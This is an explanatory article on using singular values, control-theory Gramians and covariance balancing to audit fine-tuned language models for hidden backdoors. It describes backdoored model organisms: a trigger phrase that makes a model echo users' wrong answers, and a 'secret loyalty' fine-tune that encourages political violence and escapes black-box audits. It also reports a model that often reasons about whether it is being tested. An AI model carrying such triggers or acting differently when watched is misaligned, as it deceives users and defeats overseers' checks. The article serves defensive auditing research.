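# Weight-only and input-aware low-rank analysis for finding hidden behaviors in AI models

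## The auditing problem and the linear algebra it uses

Weight-only and input-aware low-rank analysis are two ways to search a neural network for behavior that someone has hidden in it. Auditors use them mainly to look for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior, trained into a model, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a topic. In an example from Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a language model is trained to answer questions about capital cities. Some of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the answer agrees with whatever city the user suggested, right or wrong. After training, the model names the correct capital on ordinary prompts but repeats the user's mistake when the prompt begins with the phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language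 Models* (2026) studies a public case, Gaperon-8B, in which a short Latin phrase switches the output from English to French.

Usually, someone has taken an openly available model (the base model), trained it further on data of their own choosing (fine-tuning), and passed on the result. The auditor has the weights of both models but doesn't know the trigger or the behavior and has no access to the training data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) assume exactly this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. Khilar also gives the auditor a handful of harmless fine-tunes of the same base model, but forbids running the suspect model because it is untrusted software. Such situations are common. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of a single model, Llama-2 7B, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025.

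Ordinary testing catches a backdoor only if some test prompt contains the trigger. Language models process text as word fragments called tokens. For a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ strings of that length. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 185,000 years.

Auditors also struggle to activate a trigger that is a type of situation rather than a fixed phrase. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned an open chat model at three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user's views favored a particular politician. The behavior appeared in about 70% of held-out conversations that met this condition. They then questioned the models with five techniques, including direct interrogation and supplying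 the opening words of an incriminating answer. When the auditor didn't know who the politician was, every technique had a detection rate of 0% on every trained model, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation activated the behavior. When the auditor did know, the rate rose to at most 17%. Each 0% comes from only thirty completions, so the true rate could be several percent, but the result was the same across all five techniques and seven trained models. Recent models also often reason about whether they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of episodes in a pre-release evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

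### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, consists mostly of large matrices. The numbers in these matrices, called weights, are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they change with every prompt. An auditor can inspect the weights without running any prompts, but can inspect activations only for prompts that someone has chosen to run.

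At each token position a transformer carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, attention (which moves information between positions) and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP (which processes each position separately). In the notation of Petrowitsch and colleagues, layer $\ell$ changes the stream $h$ in two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + W^{\text{attn}}_\ell\, a_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + W^{\text{down}}_\ell\, m_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

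Here $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ stand for everything that attention and the MLP compute before their last matrices, $W^{\text{attn}}$ and $W^{\text{down}}$. The layer can add to the stream only through these two matrices, so they are called writer matrices. The reader matrices, which include the query, key and value matrices of attention, take the stream as input. Roughly speaking, an auditor looks for the trigger in the reader matrices and for the behavior in the writer matrices.

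For any one of these matrices, the weight difference is $\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$. If the same activation $a$ enters both versions, their outputs differ by $\Delta W a$, which is the starting point for Zhong and Raghunathan. In the running models the activations differ as well, because fine-tuning has changed the earlier layers too. The full difference in output is

$$W_{\text{suspect}}\,a_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}\,a_{\text{base}} = \Delta W\,a_{\text{suspect}} + W_{\text{base}}\,(a_{\text{suspect}} - a_{\text{base}}),$$

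and an auditor who reads $\Delta W$ one matrix at a time sees nothing of the last term.

The form of $\Delta W$ depends a good deal on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices whose scaled product is the change, $\Delta W = sBA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $s$ is a scaling factor. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, full fine-tuning trains $mn$ numbers and LoRA trains only $r(m+n)$ (*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, 2024). With $m = n = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of almost 17 million. Developers can merge $sBA$ into the base weights before use (*BaLoRA*, 2026), so a model may arrive with no visible adapter. Subtracting the base weights recovers $sBA$, up to rounding.

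Rounding can affect weight updates more than one would expect. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared successive releases of the open model OLMo 2 and found that 52% of the entries in one update were exactly zero because both releases stored the same 16-bit number. Much of the rest was no larger than rounding error.

### Singular values and rank

A weight difference with millions of entries is unreadable as it stands. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into separate input-output pairs, each with its own gain. Take a very small weight difference:

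$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ -2 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1, 1)$ comes out as $(6, -6)$, six times as long and pointing another way. The input $(1, -1)$ comes out as $(2, 2)$, twice as long. The two inputs are at right angles to each other, and so are the two outputs. Every matrix has a set of such pairs. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two inputs scaled to length one, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the outputs likewise, then

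$$\Delta W = 6\,u_1 v_1^\top + 2\,u_2 v_2^\top.$$

The gains 6 and 2 are the singular values, written $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The vectors $v_i$ and $u_i$ are the singular directions on the input and the output side. No input grows by more than a factor of 6, so the largest singular value is the matrix's greatest possible gain. For an arbitrary activation $a$,

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top a)\,u_i .$$

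For each $i$, the matrix multiplies the component of $a$ along $v_i$ by the gain $\sigma_i$ and adds the result along $u_i$. The gain comes from the weights alone, while the component $v_i^\top a$ also depends on the input. Most disagreements between weight-only and input-aware analysis come from the product of these two factors.

In a writer matrix, $u_i$ is a direction in the residual stream and $v_i$ is a pattern over the layer's hidden units. If a backdoor makes a group of hidden units push the model in one direction, Petrowitsch and colleagues expect a large singular value with $v_i$ concentrated on those units. This expectation is reasonable, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it. Flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves $\Delta W$ unchanged, so an auditor has to examine each direction with both signs.

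The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, here two. A LoRA update has rank at most $r$, and *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026), for instance, mostly uses $r = 64$. A low-rank approximation keeps the $k$ largest singular values and drops the rest, and no other matrix of rank $k$ comes closer to the original in squared error. Keeping only $6\,u_1v_1^\top$ in the example gives

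$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ -3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of the original matrix add up to 40, and those of the approximation add up to 36. This sum of squares, often called the energy, equals the sum of the squared singular values, so one of the two directions accounts for 90% of it.

Plain rank tells an auditor little about a full fine-tune, because practically every singular value is at least slightly above zero. Stable rank is less sensitive to tiny values. It divides the total energy by the energy of the strongest direction:

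$$\operatorname{sr}(\Delta W) = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the energy, and $\|\cdot\|_2$, the spectral norm, is the largest singular value. The example has stable rank $40/36$, or about 1.1. A large square matrix of random numbers with $n$ rows has a stable rank of about $n/4$.

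These measures can give quite different impressions of the same update. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) counted the directions needed to hold 90% of the energy after full training on code, and got 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank. It found the spectra of the fine-tuned matrices unremarkable, since adding weak random noise to a matrix could produce similar ones. Altaf compared the updates themselves with random matrices of the same shape. In a half-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on instructions, 97% of the update's singular values exceeded one hundredth of the largest, compared with 99.6% for noise, which makes the update look nearly random. But its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its top direction held 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise. The measures differ because a full fine-tune has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak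 ones. Altaf found the same shape in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The top directions of a LoRA update may hold nearly all of its energy, whereas those of a full fine-tune leave most of the energy in the tail. An auditor who reads only the top directions is assuming that the backdoor lies there. Concentration is also not evidence that an update serves a purpose. The most concentrated updates in Altaf's training runs came from text with its words in scrambled order, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies.

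### Covariance and principal components

The same algebra applies to activations. Run $N$ sample inputs, record the activation $a_i$ at some point in the network for each, and let $\mu$ be their average. The covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - \mu)(a_i - \mu)^\top$$

records how much the activations vary along each direction and which coordinates vary together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variance, in order. It amounts to an SVD of the centered activations in place of the weights, so its ranking depends on which inputs went in.

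Suppose the sample inputs to the small matrix above have standard deviation 3 along $v_2$ and only 0.1 along $v_1$. PCA of the inputs ranks $v_2$ first, although the SVD of $\Delta W$ ranks $v_1$ first. $\Delta W$ turns these inputs into changes with standard deviation $2 \times 3 = 6$ along $u_2$ and $6 \times 0.1 = 0.6$ along $u_1$. The direction with the smaller singular value therefore accounts for 99% of the variance that the fine-tune adds on this sample. A new input along $v_1$ would still be multiplied by 6.

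Zhong and Raghunathan encountered this problem with a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The first two principal components separated triggered prompts from prompts without the trigger when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten among several hundred. An auditor who does not know the trigger would normally have no triggered prompts in the sample.

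### Model organisms and error rates

Researchers can score an auditing method only on models whose hidden behaviors they already know, so they deliberately train models to have a known hidden behavior, called model organisms. They use two measures to check whether a backdoored model organism is a good test: the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts that produce the behavior, and clean accuracy, which is performance without the trigger. Khilar considers a backdoor working if the attack success rate is near 100% and stealthy if clean accuracy stays the same, at about 88% on the capital-city task.

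Finding something in a model organism that is absent from the base model is only weak evidence of a hidden behavior, because harmless fine-tuning changes the weights too. Khilar ranked all tokens by how strongly the weight difference acts on them in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model, and the two rankings correlated at 0.78. Most of what such a ranking picks up is therefore unrelated to any backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues guard against a related mistake with a control model trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their results looked like detections when compared with the base model, but comparison with the controls showed that they were not.

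The true positive rate is the share of backdoored cases that a method flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases it flags. Lamerton and Roger show that either rate can be very misleading on its own. An automated auditing agent that knew both the politician and the activating condition drew loyal-looking answers from the smallest trained model in 40% of its audits, compared with 70% for the same model before any such training.

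The meaning of an error rate also depends on whether a method classifies whole models or single prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, WeightWatch, classifies prompts. On fifteen models with one type of backdoor, it flagged every triggered prompt and 0.56% of a sample of ordinary ones. At that rate, a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would get 5,600 false alarms daily. A method that classifies models raises far fewer alarms, but researchers can seldom train more than a few dozen models to test it on, so its error rates are much less certain.

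Weight-only analysis ranks directions from the weights alone, usually by singular value. Input-aware analysis ranks them by how strongly a chosen set of inputs excites them (reachability, in control theory) and sometimes also by their effect on the output (observability). Input-aware analysis can miss the direction a hidden behavior's trigger uses, because the chosen inputs almost certainly don't include the trigger, while weight-only analysis can give a high rank to a direction that no input ever excites. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a direction's size in the weights can reveal a behavior that activations on sample inputs do not.

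## Reachability, observability and balanced truncation

Control engineers had to tell large internal quantities from consequential ones long before anyone audited a neural network. Their standard model is a linear system:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t).$$

At each time step $t$, the system receives an input vector $u(t)$ and produces an output vector $y(t)$. It also keeps a state $x(t)$ of $n$ numbers. $B$ determines how inputs affect the state, $A$ how the state carries over to the next step, and $C$ how the state affects the output. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, stressed that only the inputs and outputs are physical quantities an observer can measure. The state is an abstraction, and one can write it in any coordinates. Much of the older literature uses continuous time, with a derivative in place of $x(t+1)$ and integrals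 in place of the sums below, but the ideas are the same.

### Reachable and observable states

Start the system at rest, $x(0) = 0$, and apply inputs for $n$ steps. The state is then

$$x(n) = B\,u(n-1) + AB\,u(n-2) + \dots + A^{n-1}B\,u(0).$$

A state is reachable if some choice of inputs produces it. The reachable states are the linear combinations of the columns of $[B,\ AB,\ \dots,\ A^{n-1}B]$. Running the system for more than $n$ steps reaches no new states, because $A^n$ is a linear combination of lower powers of $A$. Many authors call these states "controllable".

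To test observability, we switch the inputs off and start from a state $x(0)$. The outputs are then $Cx(0)$, $CAx(0)$, $CA^2x(0)$ and so on. If they are all zero, the state is unobservable, and adding it to any other state never changes the output.

Chen's lecture notes *ME 547* give small examples of both failures. In one system, $x_1(t+1) = x_1(t) + x_2(t) + u(t)$ and $x_2(t+1) = x_2(t)$. The input never affects $x_2$, so $x_2$ stays at zero if it starts there, but a nonzero $x_2$ would strongly affect $x_1$. In another system, $x_1(t+1) = x_1(t) + u(t)$, $x_2(t+1) = x_1(t) + x_2(t)$, and the output is $x_1$ alone. Here $x_2$ accumulates the values of $x_1$ and can grow very large without affecting the output.

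Kalman proved that some change of coordinates always splits the state into four groups of variables: those both reachable and observable, those reachable only, those observable only, and those that are neither. Write $g_1$ to $g_4$ for the groups in that order, and $g_i^+$ for the value of a group one step later. The system then takes the form

$$\begin{aligned}
g_1^+ &= A_{11}\,g_1 + A_{13}\,g_3 + B_1 u,\\
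g_2^+ &= A_{21}\,g_1 + A_{22}\,g_2 + A_{23}\,g_3 + A_{24}\,g_4 + B_2 u,\\
g_3^+ &= A_{33}\,g_3,\\
g_4^+ &= A_{43}\,g_3 + A_{44}\,g_4,\\
y &= C_1\,g_1 + C_3\,g_3 .
\end{aligned}$$

The equations for $g_3$ and $g_4$ don't contain the inputs or the reachable variables, so both groups stay at zero if the system starts at rest. The groups $g_2$ and $g_4$ don't appear in the output equation or in the equations for $g_1$ and $g_3$, so they don't affect the output, directly or indirectly. If the system starts at rest, its response to the inputs therefore depends only on $A_{11}$, $B_1$ and $C_1$. Gilbert (1963) proved a similar partition, and Kalman credits that work with helping to establish the theorem.

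Kalman concluded that experiments on a system's inputs and outputs can identify only its reachable and observable part, up to a choice of coordinates. One of the paper's examples has four variables that all appear to interact, with coefficients as large as 43. After the change of coordinates, a single variable carries the signal from input to output. Another variable is reachable but unobservable, and it grows exponentially without affecting the output. Neither the size of the coefficients nor the size of the internal activity indicates which variable links input to output.

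The four-part split is too sensitive to small errors to apply directly to measured or trained matrices. Moore (1981), in *Principal component analysis in linear systems*, pointed out that an arbitrarily small change in a model can change the dimensions of Kalman's groups. If rounding turns a zero in $B$ into $10^{-9}$, an unreachable variable becomes reachable, though this makes no practical difference. A useful measure has to express how reachable and how observable a direction is.

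### Gramians and Hankel singular values

Suppose the inputs are random noise with variance 1, independent from one component to the next and from one step to the next. After a long run the state is

$$x(t) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} A^i B\,u(t-1-i).$$

The terms are independent, so their covariances add up:

$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} A^i B B^\top (A^\top)^i .$$

This matrix is the reachability Gramian (usually "controllability Gramian"). The sum converges if the system is stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude below 1. Splitting off the first term leaves $A$ times the same sum times $A^\top$, which gives the Lyapunov equation

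$$P = BB^\top + APA^\top .$$

It is linear in the entries of $P$, so a computer can solve it without simulating any inputs.

$P$ also determines how much input is needed to reach a state. Rahn (2001), in *A Balanced Truncation Primer*, measures this by the smallest total of squared inputs that drives the system from rest to a state $x_0$, which equals $x_0^\top P^{-1} x_0$. If one principal direction of $P$ has four times the variance of another, reaching a state of the same size along it takes a quarter of the total squared input.

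The observability Gramian $Q$ measures what happens afterwards. Release the system from $x_0$ with no further input and add up the squared outputs:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\|CA^i x_0\|^2 = x_0^\top Q\,x_0, \qquad Q = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(A^\top)^i C^\top C A^i, \qquad Q = C^\top C + A^\top Q A .$$

Ranking directions by only one of these matrices can lead an engineer to delete an important direction. In Rahn's example, the least observable direction in a system is also extremely easy to excite, so a small input can push the state far enough along it to change the output noticeably.

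Reachability and observability can be combined by following a signal all the way through. Let $R = [B,\ AB,\ A^2B,\ \dots]$ be the matrix that turns all past inputs into the present state, and let $O$, with rows $C$, $CA$, $CA^2$ and so on, turn the present state into all future outputs. The product $OR$ maps past inputs directly to future outputs. Its block in row $i$ and column $j$, counting from zero, is $CA^{i+j}B$. A matrix whose entries depend only on $i+j$ is a Hankel matrix, so its singular values are the Hankel singular values of the system. Since $RR^\top = P$ and $O^\top O = Q$, they are

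$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i(PQ)},$$

where $\lambda_i$ denotes the $i$-th largest eigenvalue. Hankel singular values are therefore ordinary singular values, but of the whole path from input to output, where an SVD of $A$, $B$ or $C$ covers only one stage of it.

### Coordinates and balanced truncation

Anyone may describe the same system with a different state $z = Tx$, where $T$ is any invertible matrix. The matrices become

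$$A \to TAT^{-1},\qquad B \to TB,\qquad C \to CT^{-1},$$

and every input still produces the same output. The Gramians change to $TPT^\top$ and $T^{-\top}QT^{-1}$. In their product the inner factors cancel:

$$PQ \to TPT^\top\, T^{-\top}QT^{-1} = T\,(PQ)\,T^{-1}.$$

This matrix has the same eigenvalues as $PQ$, so the Hankel singular values don't depend on the coordinates.

The singular values of $A$, $B$ and $C$ do. Take $A$ with 0.9 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and describe the system by $z_1 = x_1 + 10x_2$ and $z_2 = x_2$. Then

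$$TAT^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values have changed from 0.9 and 0.5 to about 4.13 and 0.11, although the system's behavior has not changed. $B$ and $C$ are even easier to alter. Measuring one state variable in units a hundred times smaller multiplies its row of $B$ by 100 and divides its column of $C$ by 100. Rotations leave all singular values unchanged, but $T$ need not be a rotation.

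A change of coordinates $T$ makes $P$ and $Q$ equal and diagonal, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal. We can find it by factoring the Gramians as $P = XX^\top$ and $Q = YY^\top$, computing the SVD $Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top$, and setting $T = \Sigma^{-1/2}U^\top Y^\top$. In these balanced coordinates, each direction is as reachable as it is observable, and its Hankel singular value measures both.

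Balanced truncation, which Moore introduced, keeps the $r$ highest-ranked coordinates and deletes the others. The smaller system uses the top left $r \times r$ block of the balanced $A$, the first $r$ rows of $B$ and the first $r$ columns of $C$. If $\sigma_r$ is strictly larger than $\sigma_{r+1}$, the smaller system is stable, and its output $\hat y$ satisfies

$$\|y - \hat y\| \;\le\; 2\,(\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\,\|u\|$$

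for every input $u$, starting from rest. Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares over all time steps. *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020) credits the bound to Enns and the stability result to Pernebo and Silverman.

The bound resembles the one for low-rank approximation of a matrix, where keeping only the $r$ largest singular values causes an error of at most $\sigma_{r+1}$ times the size of the input. The bound for balanced truncation is looser because it uses twice the sum of the discarded values, but no system with only $r$ state variables can guarantee an error below $\sigma_{r+1}$. The bound also holds for the worst possible input, even if the system has never received it. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) uses balanced truncation to shrink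 neural networks whose layers contain linear systems of this form.

### Three separate channels

A system of three channels that don't interact shows how far the rankings can diverge. Each channel has its own input, one state variable and its own output:

$$x_i(t+1) = a_i x_i(t) + b_i u_i(t), \qquad y_i(t) = c_i x_i(t).$$

The Gramians are then diagonal, and each entry is a geometric series. For one channel,

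$$P = \frac{b^2}{1-a^2}, \qquad Q = \frac{c^2}{1-a^2}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{PQ} = \frac{|bc|}{1-a^2}.$$

| Channel | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | State variance $P$ | Observability $Q$ | Hankel value $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 | 10.3 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 5.26 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

Ranking the channels by the size of $A$, a weight-only measure, gives the order 1, 3, 2. Ranking them by state variance, as PCA of the activations would, gives 3, 2, 1, and ranking them by Hankel value gives 2, 1, 3.

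If the analyst can keep only one channel, ranking by the size of $A$ or by state variance deletes channel 2, which turns a long constant input of 1 into an output of $bc/(1-a) = 2$. The Hankel ranking keeps channel 2. Its worst error is 0.2, from a constant input to channel 1, and the error bound is $2 \times (0.10 + 0.05)$, or about 0.31.

Channels 1 and 3 are at opposite ends of the variance ranking, but their input-output behavior is nearly the same, since $bc = 0.01$ in both. Most of the difference between them comes from the units used to measure the state. Measuring the state of channel 1 in units a hundred times smaller makes $b = 1$ and $c = 0.01$. Its variance then rises from 0.001 to 10.3, moving it from last place to first, but its Hankel value stays at 0.10.

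Raising $b$ in channel 1 from 0.01 to 1, with $c$ left at 1, is a real change to the system. The Hankel value rises a hundredfold to about 10.3, the largest of the three, although $A$ and $C$ are unchanged. Channel 1 was already the most persistent and the most visible in the output, but the inputs hardly reached it before the change.

### Which inputs a Gramian assumes

The formula for $P$ assumes inputs of equal strength in every component, with no pattern over time. If the actual inputs have covariance $S$ and are still independent from step to step, the covariance of the state becomes

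$$P_S = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} A^i B\,S\,B^\top (A^\top)^i .$$

This is the ordinary Gramian of a system with $BS^{1/2}$ in place of $B$. In the three-channel system, if the input to channel 2 has standard deviation 0.05 instead of 1, its Hankel value falls from 1.33 to 0.067, below that of channel 1. If that input is always zero in the sample, channel 2 drops out of the ranking.

A direction can therefore look hard to reach for two reasons. Channel 1 may have $b = 0.01$ in its weights, or it may have $b = 1$ but receive sampled inputs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Both cases give the same $P_S$ and the same Hankel value of 0.10. But a constant input of 1 produces an output of 0.2 in the first case and 20 in the second. An analyst who measures only how much the state varies on sample inputs cannot tell the two cases apart, but reading $B$ would distinguish them.

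With $P_S$, the error bound applies to the rescaled input $S^{-1/2}u$. An input along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 counts as a hundred times its actual size, so its guarantee is a hundred times weaker. There is no guarantee for directions in which the sample never varies. Unlike a Gramian that weights all input directions equally, which covers all possible inputs, one estimated from a sample gives a bound that weakens as inputs become less typical.

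A channel's effect on the output also depends on how its input changes over time. With its original weights, channel 1 turns a constant input of 1 into an output of 0.2. If the input alternates between 1 and −1, the output settles into alternating between about 0.005 and −0.005. MathWorks' documentation page *Balanced Truncation Model Reduction* describes an option that computes Hankel values over only a chosen frequency range. The software then ranks states active outside that range low and can delete them. Analysts can also limit the Gramians to a fixed number of time steps, but this weakens the error guarantee. The bound in *Numerical computation and new output bounds for time-limited balanced truncation* (2019) has one term proportional to the largest discarded value and further terms that come from the time limit.

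### Nonlinear systems

In a linear system, doubling an input doubles the response, and how reachable or observable a direction is doesn't depend on the current state. A nonlinear system, such as a neural network, has neither property, so no single pair of Gramians describes it. The simplest remedy is to linearize the system by replacing it with its best linear approximation near one operating point, then compute $P$ and $Q$ for that approximation. The result may be useless far from that point.

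Empirical Gramians use simulations of the full system instead. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Nonlinear Model Reduction in Power Systems*, describe the procedure. For reachability, start at the operating point $x_0$ and apply an impulse of size $c_m$ to one input at a time. Record how the state moves and average over $s$ different sizes:

$$W_c = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i,m}\frac{1}{c_m^2}\sum_t \big(x^{(i,m)}(t)-x_0\big)\big(x^{(i,m)}(t)-x_0\big)^\top .$$

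The index $i$ runs over the inputs. The full method also repeats the impulses in several rotated sets of directions. For observability, displace one state variable at a time and record how far the output departs from its undisturbed course. Entry $(i,j)$ of the observability matrix multiplies the departure caused by displacing variable $i$ with the one caused by displacing variable $j$, summed over time and again divided by $c_m^2$. The rest is ordinary balancing. (Qi and colleagues use the term "Hankel singular values" for the eigenvalues of the product itself, without the square root, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

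In a stable linear system, the response grows in proportion to $c_m$, so the division cancels the size of the impulse and the procedure returns the usual Gramians. In a nonlinear system, the result depends on the sizes chosen. For example, a component that responds only above some threshold contributes nothing if every impulse is too weak to reach it. Qi and colleagues found that the choice of impulses made little difference when they simplified a 50-generator region of a simulated power grid. Their reduced model was more accurate than one based on linearization and took about as long to run. However, a power grid is fairly smooth near its normal operating point, so their result may not carry over to systems with sharp thresholds.

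Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, raise two objections to empirical Gramians: the choice of impulses is ambiguous, and the number of simulations grows with the number of state variables. They propose to balance two covariance matrices instead. Let $F$ be the function that takes the current state and the coming inputs to the next stretch of outputs. Then

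$$W_x = \mathbb{E}\big[xx^\top\big], \qquad W_g = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x F\,(\nabla_x F)^\top\big],$$

where the averages run over states that the system visits on sample trajectories. $W_x$ is the state covariance, measured from the origin and not from the mean. $W_g$, the gradient covariance, records how strongly small changes in each direction of the state would alter the future outputs. For a stable linear system driven by unit noise, $W_x$ is $P$, and $W_g$ approaches $Q$ as the stretch of outputs gets longer. The two matrices also follow the same rules as $P$ and $Q$ under a change of coordinates, so the recipe for balancing carries over unchanged.

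The method needs gradients because observing outputs is a very inefficient way to find the directions that matter. Suppose $F$ is linear, the state has $n$ dimensions, and only $r$ directions affect the output. Otto and colleagues show that determining those directions from pairs of states and outputs alone takes at least $n - r$ pairs, whereas $r$ gradients are generally enough. If $n$ is 100,000 and $r$ is ten, that means at least 99,990 pairs or generally ten gradients. Each gradient takes about as much computation as a simulation, because one can compute it by running the linearized equations backward in time. Backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks, is the same technique.

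Unlike the guarantee for linear systems, this one limits the average error over the sampled distribution, not the error for any particular input. If the states and inputs are jointly Gaussian, the best predictor of the outputs that uses only the top $r$ balanced coordinates has mean squared error at most $\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2$.

Otto and colleagues test the method on a small system in which a quantity with low variance drives everything else:

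$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + 20x_1x_3 + u,\qquad \dot x_2 = -2x_2 + 20x_2x_3 + u,\qquad \dot x_3 = -5x_3 + u,$$

with output $y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. The dot denotes the rate of change. Start all three variables at 1 and switch the input off. Then $x_3$ decays as $e^{-5t}$ and soon becomes negligible, but while it lasts it makes the other two grow. Solving the first equation gives

$$x_1(t) = \exp\!\big(-t + 4(1 - e^{-5t})\big).$$

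The variable $x_1$ rises to about 25 at $t \approx 0.6$, when $x_3$ has already fallen to 0.05. In the end, $x_1$ is $e^4 \approx 55$ times as large as it would have been without $x_3$.

PCA of these trajectories keeps two directions close to $x_1$ and $x_2$, which have almost all the variance, and drops $x_3$. The resulting two-variable model predicts no growth, as *Optimizing Oblique Projections for Nonlinear Systems using Trajectories* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2021) had already shown for the same system. Balanced truncation of the linearized system also does poorly, and gets worse as the initial push gets stronger, because linearizing at the origin removes the products $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$. Covariance balancing used only two training trajectories, but on 100 new ones it was about as accurate as a projection found by directly minimizing the prediction error.

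Their larger test used a simulated jet of fluid with 100,000 state variables. With 40 directions, PCA reconstructed the states of the flow more accurately than any other method tested at nearly all times, but the 40-variable model built on those directions missed the growth of disturbances. The researchers think this is because the strongest directions describe the flow downstream, while disturbances begin upstream, where the variance is low. The 40-variable model from covariance balancing captured the initial growth, although its later predictions were only roughly right, and covariance-balancing models with some other numbers of variables broke down on the larger disturbances. In the 2021 study, which used a lower flow speed relative to viscosity, 50 PCA directions held 99.6% of the variance and still gave poor forecasts at later times. A high share of explained variance is therefore not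 evidence that the remaining directions can be ignored for prediction.

Covariance balancing rescues directions with low variance, but it can't rescue a direction with none. If the sample states never vary along some direction, its value is zero however sensitive the output would be to it. The gradients depend on the sample as well. In the three-variable system, with the input off, the effect of the starting value of $x_3$ on $x_1$ is

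$$\frac{\partial x_1(t)}{\partial x_3(0)} = 4\,(1-e^{-5t})\,x_1(t),$$

which is zero whenever $x_1$ is zero. Had every sample trajectory started with $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, the gradients would have shown only the small direct contribution of $x_3$ to the output and no sign of its power to amplify the other two. The method found $x_3$ because both training trajectories started with all three variables active.

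## Input-aware low-rank analysis of a trained network

Covariance balancing, the method of Otto, Padovan and Rowley, needs only sample runs and gradients, and anyone who can run and differentiate a neural network can obtain both. Depth takes the place of time. Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, write a network as

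$$h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad z = g(h_L),$$

where $h_0$ is the input, $h_\ell$ holds the activations after layer $\ell$, and $z$ is the output. In a language model, $z$ contains one score (a logit) for each token that could come next. Unlike the linear systems above, such a network receives its whole input at the start, and every layer applies a different rule.

A direction counts as reachable to the extent that activations vary along it over a chosen set of inputs. The measure is the activation covariance $C$. (From here on, $C$ no longer stands for the output matrix of a linear system.) Observability comes from the Jacobian $J = \partial z/\partial h_\ell$, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each activation. Averaging over the sample gives

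$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i)^\top J(x_i).$$

For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top C v$ is the variance of the activations along $v$. A small step $\varepsilon$ along $v$ changes the output by an average squared distance of about $\varepsilon^2\, v^\top G v$. Jacobian lenses, which decode internal directions into tokens, start from the same derivatives.

$G$ takes much more computation than $C$. Calculating it exactly requires one backward pass per output, or ten per image for a ten-class classifier and tens of thousands per token for a language model. Hamadouche and Hussain suggest estimating it with fewer passes, for example by using random combinations of the outputs. If $s$ is a vector of random signs, one backward pass gives $J^\top s$, and the average of $J^\top s s^\top J$ over many draws approaches $J^\top J$.

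### The best approximation of one matrix

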